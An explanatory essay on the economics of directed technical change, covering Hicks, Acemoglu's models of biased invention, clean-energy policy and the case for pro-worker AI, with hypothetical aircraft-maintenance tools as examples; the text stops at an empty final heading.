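# Is the Direction of AI a Policy Choice? The Economics of Directed Technical Change and Its Consequences for AI Safety

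## What it means to say that technology has a direction

Directed technical change is an economic theory about what people invent, as distinct from how much they invent. According to the theory, profits, prices and public policy influence which kinds of technology firms and researchers develop. Economists first applied it to wages and industrial machinery, later to energy and medicine, and more recently to AI. Those who apply it to AI conclude that market necessity does not fix what developers build AI to do, how fast it spreads or how far it replaces workers. Taxes, subsidies, public research money and developers' own outlook have some influence, and a society can deliberately change several of these.

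Economists have usually treated technology as coming from outside the economy. According to the climate economist Nordhaus in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, most models assume that basic scientific and technological forces determine the rate and direction of technical change, and that prices, taxes and regulation affect neither. Economists can use such a model to study how to share the gains from AI, but not whether a different tax code would have produced different AI.

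### Two tools for one job

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) uses the example of aircraft mechanics and avionics technicians to compare hypothetical AI tools that an airline might buy. The United States had 161,000 of these workers in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training and, for full status, a federal certificate.

One of them, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, consists of cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat, plus software that tells the wearer what to do next. The wearer needs no training beyond the use of ordinary hand tools. The airline gets its repairs more cheaply, and passengers may eventually pay less. But the airline no longer has a reason to pay a technician's wage for skills it doesn't need, so pay would fall even if it hired more people.

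The other tool, the AMT Assistant (AMT is the trade's abbreviation for these technicians), works with a trained technician, who uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes from the aircraft bay. The software suggests which tests to run, fills in the regulatory paperwork and forecasts when the plane will be fit to fly. It also generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. With this help, the technician can take on rarer and harder faults. Experienced staff may still lose something, because novices using the Assistant can do work that once needed a veteran. Both products could use the same sort of cameras, manuals and repair records, but their designers intended different roles for the technician.

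A task is a piece of work that goes into making a good or providing a service, such as finding the fault in a pump, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation is technology that moves a task from people to machines or software. A robot that installs electrical cable on a building site automates a task, whereas an electric cable stripper only lets the electrician do the same task faster. A new task is work that did not exist before a technology and that needs human expertise, such as planning fibre-optic wiring for an office block. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider these closer to more of the old work than to new work because almost anyone could learn them quickly. They use the term "pro-worker AI" only for AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers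 can do.

The labour share is the part of national income, or of the value added by an industry or firm, that workers receive as wages and benefits. If a bakery adds £100 of value to its flour and pays £60 of that in wages, its labour share is 60 per cent. If it then buys a machine that shapes the loaves and lets a baker go, its labour share falls. In the framework of *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), automation always lowers the labour share of value added, and new tasks always raise it. Wages don't have to fall when the labour share does, because total value added can grow faster than the share shrinks.

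Between 1981 and 2016, labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 per cent, and labour's share of national income fell from 58 to 52 per cent. The American labour share had risen over the first eight decades of the twentieth century, even though machines had been taking over tasks since the eighteenth. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two periods mainly to new tasks, and cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

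### Direction, pace and bias

The direction of technology means which uses and factors of production (labour, land, machines and other inputs) new inventions serve. Its pace is how fast people invent and adopt technology. The bias towards replacing labour is one aspect of direction, but it gets most of the attention in writing on AI, and authors sometimes use "direction" to mean only that bias.

The direction of a technology covers more than its effect on jobs. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, notes that the same advances in chemistry by Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch led both to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly increased harvests, and to the large-scale production of more powerful explosives. The difference between those two uses has little to do with how many workers a factory employs. Similarly, a government that moved AI research money from targeted advertising to drug discovery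 would change the direction of AI but might barely change its effect on jobs.

A policy can change the pace of technology without changing its bias. Suppose a regulator made airlines wait five years before adopting any AI maintenance tool. Technicians would keep their pay for those five years, then lose it if the Automator was still the product on sale. A subsidy for tools like the Assistant would instead change the bias, and could even speed up adoption. In practice, one measure often affects both. A tax on automation would shift development away from automation and also slow the field by making some projects unprofitable. But slowing AI and making it complement workers are different goals, and evidence that a policy achieves one is not evidence that it achieves the other.

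### Why profit and social value can part

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make a decision and that prices leave out. The usual example is smoke from a coal-fired power station, which the neighbours breathe but the customers do not pay for. Because coal then looks cheaper than it is, improvements to coal-burning equipment look more profitable than they should, and engineers spend too much time on them.

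A markup is the gap between a product's price and the cost of producing one more unit. Inventors profit from markups, so a field with large markups attracts research even if the public would benefit more from research elsewhere. Acemoglu points to the melanoma drug Yervoy, which extends life by about four months and which its maker introduced in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses. Medicines that treat disease appear to carry higher markups than measures that prevent it. If so, companies have a reason to neglect prevention, however valuable it is to patients.

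The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or product can replace another when relative prices change. It is high for butter and margarine, which replace each other easily, and zero for left and right shoes, which can't replace each other at all. If the cost of machines falls by 1 per cent relative to wages and firms respond by using 2 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2, and firms spend more on machines relative to labour than before, even though each machine is cheaper. If they use only half a per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5, and spending on machines relative to labour falls. Much of the theory therefore depends on whether the elasticity between two inputs is above or below 1.

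### From Hicks to 1998

The elasticity of substitution and the idea of directed invention both come from "Distribution and Economic Progress", a chapter of *The Theory of Wages* by the British economist Hicks (1932). Hicks noticed that most important inventions seemed to save labour. He could think of few that clearly saved capital, wireless being the standard example. He proposed that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention", and in particular to invention that economises on whatever has become expensive. In his account, capital in Europe had grown faster than the labour force for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive, and inventors had responded. He also considered two other explanations, but neither satisfied him. Labour-saving inventions might only attract more notice because displacing workers causes more trouble, or modern physics and mechanics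 might simply lend themselves to heavy machinery.

Hicks called inventions of this kind "induced" and the rest "autonomous", and he saw no reason why autonomous inventions should favour either labour or capital. His theory therefore did not require every invention to be a response to prices. He also allowed that an induced invention could lower workers' earnings in absolute terms if it would have been profitable even at the old wages. But he thought a general fall in wages very unlikely.

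Thirty years later the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk used similar reasoning to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers adopted machines faster than British ones. He pointed to "the dearness and inelasticity of American, compared with British, labour" (quoted in Acemoglu 2010, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*). British engineers who toured the United States in the 1850s did describe highly mechanised factories, but other studies found that America had higher interest rates than Britain and a smaller stock of manufacturing capital, which is hard to square with widespread mechanisation. *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox* (James and Skinner 1984) proposes that the engineers were most impressed by only a few industries, which relied on skilled workers. If this is right, Habakkuk's explanation fits parts of American industry better than the whole.

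Hicks's intuition also holds for only some technologies. Expensive labour makes a labour-saving machine more attractive, but it also cuts firms' profits and leaves fewer workers to use any new equipment. Acemoglu showed that labour scarcity speeds up technical advance when new technology lowers the value of an extra worker to the firm, and slows it down when new technology raises that value.

Economists first tried to turn the intuition into mathematics in the 1960s. In the models of Charles Kennedy, Emmanuel Drandakis, Edmund Phelps and others, a firm could make its labour more productive or its capital more productive, and faster progress on one meant slower progress on the other. The firm chose the mix that reduced its costs fastest at that moment. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, writes the quantity that the firm maximises in a form equivalent to

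R = s × g(L) + (1 − s) × g(K)

where s is labour's share of income, and g(L) and g(K) are the growth rates of labour's and capital's productivity. If wages are 70 per cent of the total, a 1 per cent gain in the productivity of labour is worth 0.7 per cent and the same gain for capital only 0.3 per cent, so the firm leans towards labour. This is close to what Hicks had in mind.

The modellers used a rule of thumb in which a firm cares only about how fast its costs are falling today, although a firm that seeks profit would look years ahead. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, explains why they did not model that behaviour. A firm that doubled its workers and machines and also improved its technology would more than double its output. Under perfect competition it would therefore want to expand without limit, and the calculation of its most profitable plan would have no sensible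 answer. Acemoglu calls such rules of thumb "ad hoc" and notes that their exact form had a decisive effect on the results, which is a serious fault in a theory meant to explain the direction of invention.

The remedy came from the growth theory of around 1990, in which Paul Romer and others separated the inventor from the user. The inventor has a monopoly on a new machine and sells it to many competing firms, which take the available machines as given. Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, let inventors choose which workers to design machines for, and Michael Kiley published a related model a year later. The puzzle was the pay of American graduates. Their relative numbers rose by 7.7 percentage points between 1940 and 1970, and the extra pay that a degree brought fell slightly, as supply and demand would predict. Between 1970 and 1990 their numbers rose by 11.6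 points, but the extra pay went up. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu (1997) argued that new technologies favour skilled workers "by design" and not by nature, because more graduates meant more customers for the tools graduates use, which led inventors to make more of those tools. Inventors could therefore have reason to design for plentiful workers as well as to economise on whatever was scarce, as Hicks had proposed, and economists working on the theory have had to weigh these two forces against each other ever since.

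### What "policy choice" claims

If inventors respond to prices and markets, then whatever changes prices and markets also affects invention, and much of that is public policy. In the aircraft example, American technicians without a certificate must work under a certified mechanic until they have the experience to take the federal exams. As long as that rule stands, an airline cannot simply replace its mechanics with untrained staff who use the Automator. The rule therefore affects whether the Automator is worth developing, even though nobody wrote it to steer AI.

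Calling the direction of AI a policy choice means that decisions of this sort, taken together, make a real difference to what developers build, and that a society could make them with the result in mind. "Steering" refers to policy that changes the direction of technology, as opposed to redistributing income afterwards. The direction can be a choice even if that choice is collective, constrained or costly. It may be collective because one airline whose rivals have all bought the Automator may have no practical alternative, while a legislature that changes the tax on wages changes the financial incentives for every airline at once. It may be constrained because no subsidy can produce a tool that nobody knows how to make. It may be costly because discouraging the Automator would mean forgoing cheaper repairs, and perhaps cheaper tickets.

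The claim does not imply that officials can pick successful inventions in advance, or that the present direction is bad. A person could agree that taxes shape AI and still think that markets direct it better than governments would.

The answer also matters to AI safety specialists. Many of their plans assume that developers will race, each giving up caution because it expects its rivals to do so. Similarly, the economist Gans writes in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that businesses often claim they must automate to remain competitive. The safety plans' premise is sound unless policy can change the rewards that drive a race, in which case a plan that treats the race as fixed leaves out some options.

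Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson believe that firms and developers invest too little in pro-worker AI and that public policy can correct this. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, wants the state to set goals and invest to create markets, an approach she calls market shaping. Anton Korinek's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, draws on his research with Joseph Stiglitz to recommend steering AI in the near term while preparing for an economy in which human labour earns much less. Gans agrees that the direction of technology is a choice but finds Acemoglu and Johnson too gloomy about where AI is heading. The British science writer Matt Ridley argues that innovation builds up in small steps and that governments disrupt it when they try to direct it. Technological determinists go further,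 holding that social choices can barely alter technology's path.

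## How profits steer invention in Acemoglu's model

Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) combines Hicks's motive of saving on scarce inputs with the opposing pull of a large market, and shows that the elasticity of substitution determines which is stronger. The formulas below come from the simplest version of that model, in which past research in a field does not make further research there easier. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* restates the model with a term for this kind of path dependence, and its formulas match the ones below when that term is zero.

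### Inventors, machines and users

In the model, the economy makes its final product from two intermediate goods, each produced by a different group of workers. Suppose that graduates make one good and workers without a degree make the other, though the groups could be any pair. Each group uses machines that only it can operate. The level of technology in each good's sector is the number of machine varieties that inventors have designed for it, and more varieties make each worker there more productive.

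Researchers own the machines they invent and sell them at a markup, so they choose to invent for the sector where a new machine will earn more. Their combined choices determine the direction of technology.

If markups are the same in both sectors, the more profitable machine is the one that sells more units. Firms buy more of a machine when more workers can use it, and when the good those workers make fetches a higher price. Let h be the number of graduates divided by the number of other workers, and p the price of the graduates' good divided by the price of the other. The profit on a machine for graduates, relative to a machine for other workers, is then

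relative profit = p^(1/β) × h

where β is labour's share of a sector's revenue. The first term is the price effect: scarce goods fetch more, so the machines that make them sell better. The second is the market-size effect: more users mean more sales.

These two effects conflict, because extra graduates also produce extra goods, which lowers p. How far it falls depends on total output, and therefore also on n, the number of varieties of machine for graduates divided by the number for other workers. Leaving out constants, the model gives

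p^(1/β) = (n × h)^(−1/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers. The higher σ is, the less the price has to fall before buyers take the extra output. Putting the second formula into the first gives

relative profit = n^(−1/σ) × h^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is above 1, the exponent on h is positive. The market-size effect then outweighs the price effect, and an increase in graduates makes it more profitable to invent for them. When σ is below 1, the price effect is stronger and inventors turn to the scarcer group, much as Hicks supposed.

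The exponent on n is always negative. Each new machine for graduates adds to their output, lowers its price and so reduces the reward for the next machine. Researchers therefore keep moving until both sectors pay equally well. If an invention costs the same in either sector, this happens when relative profit equals 1, which means that

n = h^(σ−1)

Governments can affect this calculation. A research subsidy lowers the cost of inventing for one sector. A tax on the fuel or materials that a sector uses makes its machines less profitable and, if σ is above 1, shifts researchers to the other sector.

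### What happens when the number of graduates doubles

Suppose that σ is 3 and h rises from 1 to 2. Before researchers add any machines, the price term falls to 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, but the number of users doubles, so a new machine for graduates earns about 1.59 times as much as one for other workers. Researchers therefore move to the graduates' sector, and the profit advantage shrinks as they add machines there. It disappears when n reaches 2^(3−1), or 4, which is a fourfold rise in the relative technology of graduates.

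Their relative wage follows a different path. In the model it is

relative wage = n^((σ−1)/σ) × h^(−1/σ)

Doubling h while the machines stay the same cuts graduates' relative wage to 0.79 times its original level, as ordinary supply and demand would suggest. The fourfold rise in technology then multiplies it by 4^(2/3), or about 2.52. Together, the two effects double graduates' relative wage (0.79 × 2.52 ≈ 2).

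This reversal requires an elasticity above 2. For every 1 per cent rise in h, the extra supply lowers the relative wage by 1/σ per cent. The same rise increases relative technology by σ−1 per cent, which raises the relative wage by (σ−1)²/σ per cent. Together, the two effects make the long-run relative wage h^(σ−2), which rises with h only if σ is more than 2. A higher elasticity favours the reversal because more research moves to the growing group and the extra goods from that research lower prices by less.

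The table shows what a doubling of h does at four different elasticities. Every quantity starts at 1.

| Elasticity (σ) | Relative technology, long run | Relative wage at first | Relative wage, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.79 | 2.00 |

In every row, the relative wage ends higher than it was just after the doubling. Invention shifts demand towards whichever group has become more plentiful, which Acemoglu calls weak bias. This happens even at an elasticity of 0.5, where inventors make relatively fewer machines for graduates. When two goods are poor substitutes, extra output lowers the price by more than it adds to sales, so graduates earn more if their machines improve more slowly. Acemoglu calls the full reversal in the last row strong bias.

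The model could therefore explain why the extra pay of American graduates fell slightly and then rose while their numbers kept growing. But it assumes that researchers follow profit, so it is not evidence that they do. It also gives all income to one representative household, so a loss to one group and an equal gain to another cancel out. Better machines for graduates even raise the absolute pay of other workers, because the goods those workers make become relatively scarce. This version cannot include a machine that takes over people's tasks and leaves them poorer, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's task framework can.

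### When past research attracts more research

Path dependence means that past advances in a line of technology tend to make further advances in it easier or more profitable. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu represents it with a number, δ, between 0 and 1. When δ is 0, scientists draw equally on past advances in both fields. As δ approaches 1, they draw almost entirely on advances in their own field. The number of scientists is fixed, so one field can gain scientists only if the other loses them.

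Even a little path dependence strengthens the response to a change in supply. If σ is 3 and δ is 0.1, doubling the relative number of graduates raises their relative technology about sevenfold instead of fourfold, and their relative wage almost triples.

If δ is less than 1/σ, the falling price of the leading sector's good is enough to stop its lead from growing. All scientists work on the lagging field until the two technologies reach a long-run ratio that doesn't depend on where the economy began. If δ is greater than 1/σ, a lead reinforces itself, and from almost any starting point the economy ends up advancing only one of the technologies. When σ is 3, the threshold for δ is one third. Easier substitution (a higher σ) lowers the threshold, which makes this lock-in more likely.

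A temporary subsidy can permanently change the direction of research only above this boundary. There, a subsidy that lasts long enough can take the economy past a tipping point, after which researchers stay with the new technology because it has become more profitable. Below the boundary, research drifts back to the old ratio once the subsidy ends, so a lasting change requires a permanent policy.

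### Clean and dirty energy

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, studied a case of the second kind, an economy that uses a clean input and a dirty one, roughly renewable energy and fossil fuel. Research on each input builds only on earlier research on that input. In each period, scientists choose clean or dirty research, and those who succeed improve a machine by a fixed proportion and hold a patent on it for one period.

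Besides price and market size, the relative profit of clean research here depends on a direct productivity effect, which makes a given percentage improvement worth more on a machine that is already good. When clean and dirty inputs are substitutes, the productivity and market size effects together outweigh the price effect, and scientists prefer the more advanced field. Fossil fuel starts ahead, so without policy all research goes into it forever, dirty production grows without limit, and the environment passes a point from which it cannot recover.

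A large enough subsidy moves every scientist to clean research. While the subsidy lasts, only clean machines improve. Eventually the clean field is far enough ahead that scientists would choose it anyway, and the government can withdraw the subsidy.

Whether redirecting research stops pollution also depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between the clean and dirty inputs. With the paper's figures, a temporary subsidy prevents disaster if ε is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, research stays clean after the subsidy ends, but dirty production keeps growing because progress in clean energy makes goods cheaper throughout the economy, including the machines that the dirty sector uses. The government must then regulate permanently. If ε is below 1, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect even on research, and the only way to avert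 disaster is to stop long-run growth.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider clean research that reduces the pollution from existing machines without replacing them. In that variant the subsidies have to be permanent, and they slow growth because they draw scientists away from raising productivity.

The best policy in the main model combines a carbon tax, which reduces pollution now, with a research subsidy, which changes what people invent. In one simulation, a government that used only the tax would have to set it 40 times higher at the start. Delay also reduces welfare, because the dirty field's lead grows. With an elasticity of 10 and a very low discount rate (the rate at which the model marks down future welfare), waiting ten years is as bad as losing 8.5 per cent of consumption.

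A temporary policy can also last a very long time. With an elasticity of 10, clean sources supply 90 per cent of inputs after 30 years. With an elasticity of 3, reaching that share takes more than a century, even if all research switches to clean energy immediately. If the discount rate is also higher, the best policy does not move research to clean energy until about year 50, and the carbon tax keeps rising for more than 185 years.

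Critics have concentrated on the elasticity. Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011), in *The environment and directed technical change*, a comment on an earlier draft, calculate that with an ε of 3, a 1 per cent rise in the price of dirty energy would cut demand for it by 1.5 per cent. Reviews of petrol demand put the real response at between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent. They conclude that ε is below 1, and when they run the model with 0.5, controlling the climate requires halting growth. But petrol demand today reflects the cars and pipelines that already exist, and Acemoglu and colleagues had in mind a time when people can store and transport renewable power efficiently. Hourcade and colleagues accept that energy sources may one day replace each other fairly well. If so, the optimistic result fits that later period better than the period in which a government has to start acting.

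They also dispute the claim that the switch need not slow growth much. Even with an elasticity of 10, growth in their reconstruction of the model falls from 2 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent in the first decade. When they assume that a quarter of emitted carbon stays in the air permanently, which is closer to the physical evidence, the carbon tax never returns to zero.

The model's one-period patents also increase the need for a research subsidy. An inventor whose patent lasts only one period earns nothing from the later decades in which clean energy dominates, and so needs a subsidy to work on clean energy now. *A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012) replaces these patents with long-lived ones, which makes the research subsidy much less important and the carbon tax more important. Acemoglu and colleagues had argued that there would be some case for the subsidy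 even with everlasting patents, because a clean invention also helps later inventors, who do not pay for that help. The two positions are compatible, because longer patents can reduce the need for a subsidy without eliminating it.

Other models suggest that invention changes direction more slowly. Lennox and Witajewski (2017), in *Directed Technical Change With Capital-Embodied Technologies*, build technology into long-lived equipment, which owners are reluctant to scrap. The best subsidies for clean research are then higher and last longer. Donald (2023) lets knowledge spill over between clean and dirty technologies, and applies this to American transport and electricity. A carbon price combined with a subsidy for clean innovation eventually increases clean technology a great deal, but one of the calculated half-lives is 121 years, so half the change would still remain after that time.

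The 2012 result therefore shows that a temporary policy can redirect research permanently if path dependence is strong and the two technologies are close substitutes. It is doubtful that path dependence is strong enough in real industries. Acemoglu's later estimates for car patents, in *Distorted Innovation*, put it below the required level, which means research would drift back once the policy ends.

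### Five ways the market's direction can be wrong

To judge whether the market's direction is bad, Acemoglu compares it with the direction an imaginary planner would choose. This planner can assign scientists to fields but cannot tax pollution or abolish markups. Acemoglu gives five reasons why the market's direction may differ from the planner's.

The first two are externalities and differences in markups. A high markup attracts too many scientists to a field, but it also raises the product's price and so reduces its use. That low use gives the planner a reason to improve the product further, but in the model the excess of scientists is the larger problem, so the planner moves scientists away from high-markup fields.

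Third, scientists may crowd into a field because it is exciting or good for their reputations. Acemoglu's example is digital technology, where many researchers most admire programs that match human performance, which gives them an extra reason to work on automation. Fourth, some technologies make particular groups richer or poorer, and inventors have no reason to care about inequality even if society does. A government that already spends money to raise the incomes of low-paid workers, for instance, would gain from inventions that directly raise those workers' productivity.

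The fifth reason is coordination failure. Firms may all stay with an inferior technology because no firm gains by switching alone, or they may invest too little in alternatives that the economy would need if conditions changed.

Acemoglu concentrates on externalities and markups because economists can, at least in principle, measure them. A government that corrects for a measured harm does not need to be unusually good at predicting which invention will succeed. It is hard to tell objectively whether enthusiasm for a research topic is a fad or whether an untried approach would work better. Unlike Mazzucato, Acemoglu assumes that competing firms and scientists are best placed to carry out innovation, and he grants that governments could still do worse than a distorted market.

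The measured distortions enter one formula. Let m be the share of a product's price that is profit and τ the external harm from a technology relative to its contribution to output, with subscripts for technologies 1 and 2. Then

planner's n ÷ market's n = [(m₁ ÷ m₂) × (1 − τ₂) ÷ (1 − τ₁)]^(σ ÷ (1 − δσ))

where n is now technology 2 relative to technology 1. A result below 1 means that the market does too much of technology 2. Acemoglu puts the markup on preventive health products at 46 per cent of cost and on curative ones at 170 per cent. Profit is then about 32 per cent of the price of prevention and 63 per cent of the price of cure, so the first ratio in the brackets is one half. After the exponent, the planner's ratio of curative to preventive technology is about 0.43 of the market's. The exponent grows with both substitution and path dependence, so where these are strong, a small distortion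 can change the direction of research considerably.

Even after a distortion has been measured, somebody still has to decide which category a project belongs to. This is easy for petrol and electric engines, but Hourcade and colleagues point out that even in energy the line between clean and dirty is controversial for technologies such as large-scale biofuels and nuclear power. AI software that one employer uses to replace technicians and another uses to assist them would be harder still to classify. Acemoglu also leaves some distortions unmeasured, including the tastes of researchers, which most directly concern the outlook of AI developers.

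### When the wage is higher than labour's social cost

For automation, the externality comes from the labour market. People who lose their jobs typically earn about 15 per cent less afterwards. Acemoglu takes this as a sign that the old job paid about 15 per cent more than the worker's time was worth in its next best use. The value of that next best use is the social cost of the labour. The rest of the wage is a gain to the worker, which an employer has no reason to count.

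Suppose a worker earns £100 a day and their time is worth £85 elsewhere. A machine that does the same work for £90 saves the employer £10 a day, so the employer buys it. The worker loses £15. Together they are £5 worse off, because the economy has used £90 of resources to replace £85 worth of labour. Since employers compare the machine with the £100 wage, inventors can sell automation that firms wouldn't buy if wages matched the value of workers' time elsewhere. More inventors therefore work on automation than the planner would choose.

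This argument holds only if the jobs that machines take over pay workers more than their time is worth elsewhere. If employers paid exactly that value, displaced workers would lose nothing by moving, and this reason to discourage automation would disappear. The argument also applies only to machines that replace people. A tool that makes a firm want more workers has the opposite effect, because it brings more people into jobs that pay more than their time is worth elsewhere.

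To estimate the size of the effect, Acemoglu multiplies the 15 per cent by a measure of how many jobs industrial robots remove, which gives an external harm of 7 per cent. With his estimates of substitution and path dependence, the formula gives a planner's ratio of automation to other technology of 0.82 times the market's. The welfare loss is about 1 per cent of consumption.

The 7 per cent seems to rest on a mistake in units. According to the *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation*, one more robot per thousand workers changes the share of people in work by −0.39. The calculation treats this as a fraction, which would mean that one extra robot per thousand workers puts 39 in every hundred people out of a job. The figure makes sense only as 0.39 of a percentage point, which reduces the external harm from 7 per cent to 0.07 per cent. With nothing else changed, the planner's ratio would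 be about 0.998 of the market's, so there would be almost no distortion. Robots are only a small part of automation, and a measure that included software and other machines could well produce a larger number. The reasoning about wages still gives the direction of the bias, but this calculation does not establish that the bias is large.

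## The case that firms build too much worker-replacing AI

Even if industrial robots cause almost no distortion, firms may still automate too much overall, and Acemoglu and colleagues believe they do. Their reasons in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* go beyond the wage gap in Acemoglu's model to include how managers and AI developers make money and what computer scientists admire. They think firms neglect AI's use as a collaborator for workers, which they believe has as much potential as automation. They do not oppose automation itself, which lowers costs and sometimes raises wages.

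### Five types of technology

Workers earn good pay for expertise when their job requires it and few people have it. American school crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the crossing guard's job in one to three days, but a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A technology can therefore make workers more productive and still lower their pay if it lets many more people do the same work.

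Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types, according to their effect on expertise and on the labour share.

| Type | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
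| Automation | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| New tasks | Fibre-optic wiring | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |

Better tools for existing work can raise or lower workers' earnings, depending on how far prices fall. Suppose a new cable stripper lets an electrician wire twice as many rooms a day. If the price of wiring a room then falls by more than half, the electrician earns less than before.

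The harm from automation depends on which part of a job it takes over. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but resisted AI that could write scripts, and its use was one of the issues in their 2023 strike. Studios pay screenwriters for knowing how to tell a story, and AI, unlike word processors, threatened to lower the pay for that skill.

Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do work that used to require more expertise. A medical technician with an oximeter can read a patient's blood oxygen in moments, which used to take one person to draw blood, another to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Ride-hailing apps similarly let people drive for a living without knowing the streets or holding a taxi medallion. The United States had about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. (Acemoglu and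 colleagues call this a rise of around 60 per cent, but their figures imply 170 per cent.) Over the same period, drivers' earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average. Existing drivers lost, while many more newcomers gained. Ride-hailing still does not count as pro-worker, because it made the old expertise worthless.

New tasks avoid this conflict because they require expertise that nobody has yet, so they undercut no existing experts. But the people who get the new work may not be those who lost the old. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work appeared across the same range of occupations as existing work, including skilled factory and office jobs. After 1980, automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. A technology can therefore meet the definition without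 helping the people automation has displaced. *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to the whole classification, arguing that AI's effect on labour depends on the economy and not on the technology.

### Three tools for one hangar

By these criteria, the Aviation Maintenance Automator is pure automation, but some workers would still gain from it. Pilots and cabin crew would spend less time grounded, and people without training could take maintenance jobs that pay better than their current ones.

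The AMT Assistant creates new tasks when it helps technicians solve problems that no technician could have solved before, but it also levels expertise when it helps novices do a veteran's work. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call it only "much closer" to pro-worker AI. They describe successful field trials, but both the tool and the trials are hypothetical.

Acemoglu and colleagues add a third product, AMT Liftoff, which retrains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft. Trainees practise inspections and repairs in a simulator, and the software then helps them with real problems on the job. Liftoff is fully pro-worker because Acemoglu and colleagues assume there are almost no spacecraft technicians for the trainees to compete with. They admit that such cases may be rare. The example also depends on a growing space industry, because the demand for new expertise comes from companies that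 build rockets and the AI only helps people to meet it.

### Why AI might suit collaboration

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at collaborating than at automating in most expert work. An automation tool has to be right almost every time because its user relies on it to do the job alone, whereas a collaboration tool can make more mistakes and still be useful, much as a stethoscope improves a doctor's diagnosis without replacing the doctor.

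A tool that fails at automating a task won't necessarily make a good assistant. Autor and James Manyika argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), an article for The Atlantic, that a tool cannot both automate a task and collaborate on it. If the tool does most of the work but a person has to catch its rare and dangerous errors, that person still needs full expertise, and the tool may make that expertise harder to use. Developers who want a tool to collaborate with people therefore have to design it for that from the start.

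Acemoglu gives a further reason in *Will AI replace workers? Not if we build it right*, an essay in the first issue of Microsoft AI's The Humanist Review (2026; Chinese translation in Huxiu, 2026). He writes that people learn from a few examples, by forming hypotheses, experimenting and watching others, while AI models learn from enormous datasets and are much better than people at finding patterns in them. Because the two kinds of intelligence differ so much, he thinks it more sensible to combine them than to make one imitate the other.

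Acemoglu also describes how a technical breakthrough can fail to reach users. In 1997, after injuring both arms, he began using Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was nearly 95 per cent accurate. A Belgian company bought the maker in 2000 and went bankrupt within months, and the next owner gradually turned from consumers to medical and business customers. In Acemoglu's view, speech recognition on personal computers is now only slightly better than it was in 2000. That is one user's judgement, but the story illustrates how owners' business decisions can determine who benefits from a technology.

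The reliability argument weakens as AI improves, and Acemoglu concedes in the same essay that models have advanced much faster than he and many others expected. The argument about different kinds of intelligence may hold for longer, but it also depends on what AI models remain bad at.

Some collaborative tools already exist, although only one of the examples has good evidence that it helps workers. Couriers on a Chinese delivery platform have to phone customers to get into buildings, so those with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech. Chen and colleagues studied the couriers' records and found that the gap in reviews closed and that the hearing-impaired couriers then outperformed the others.

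For two other tools, Acemoglu and colleagues have evidence that workers use them or work faster, but not that they earn more. The electrical company Schneider Electric built an assistant that compares pictures of faulty equipment with past cases and recommends repairs. Engineers who use it reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect wages to rise but have no data on them. At the US patent office, almost 80 per cent of examiners had used AI search features by June 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues only tentatively classify these features as pro-worker, because faster search might just save labour. Their classroom assistant, which would suggest how to group pupils and what to teach each group, does not exist yet, and they are helping to develop it.

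Two other examples show why the definition can be hard to apply. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their work and checks the result with a camera. Amazon Flex is an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use fairly similar technology, but they call only Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker because its designers intended to give workers more independence. They do not know whether employers would eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. A government that subsidised such an app could therefore end up paying for surveillance.

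### Why firms might automate too much

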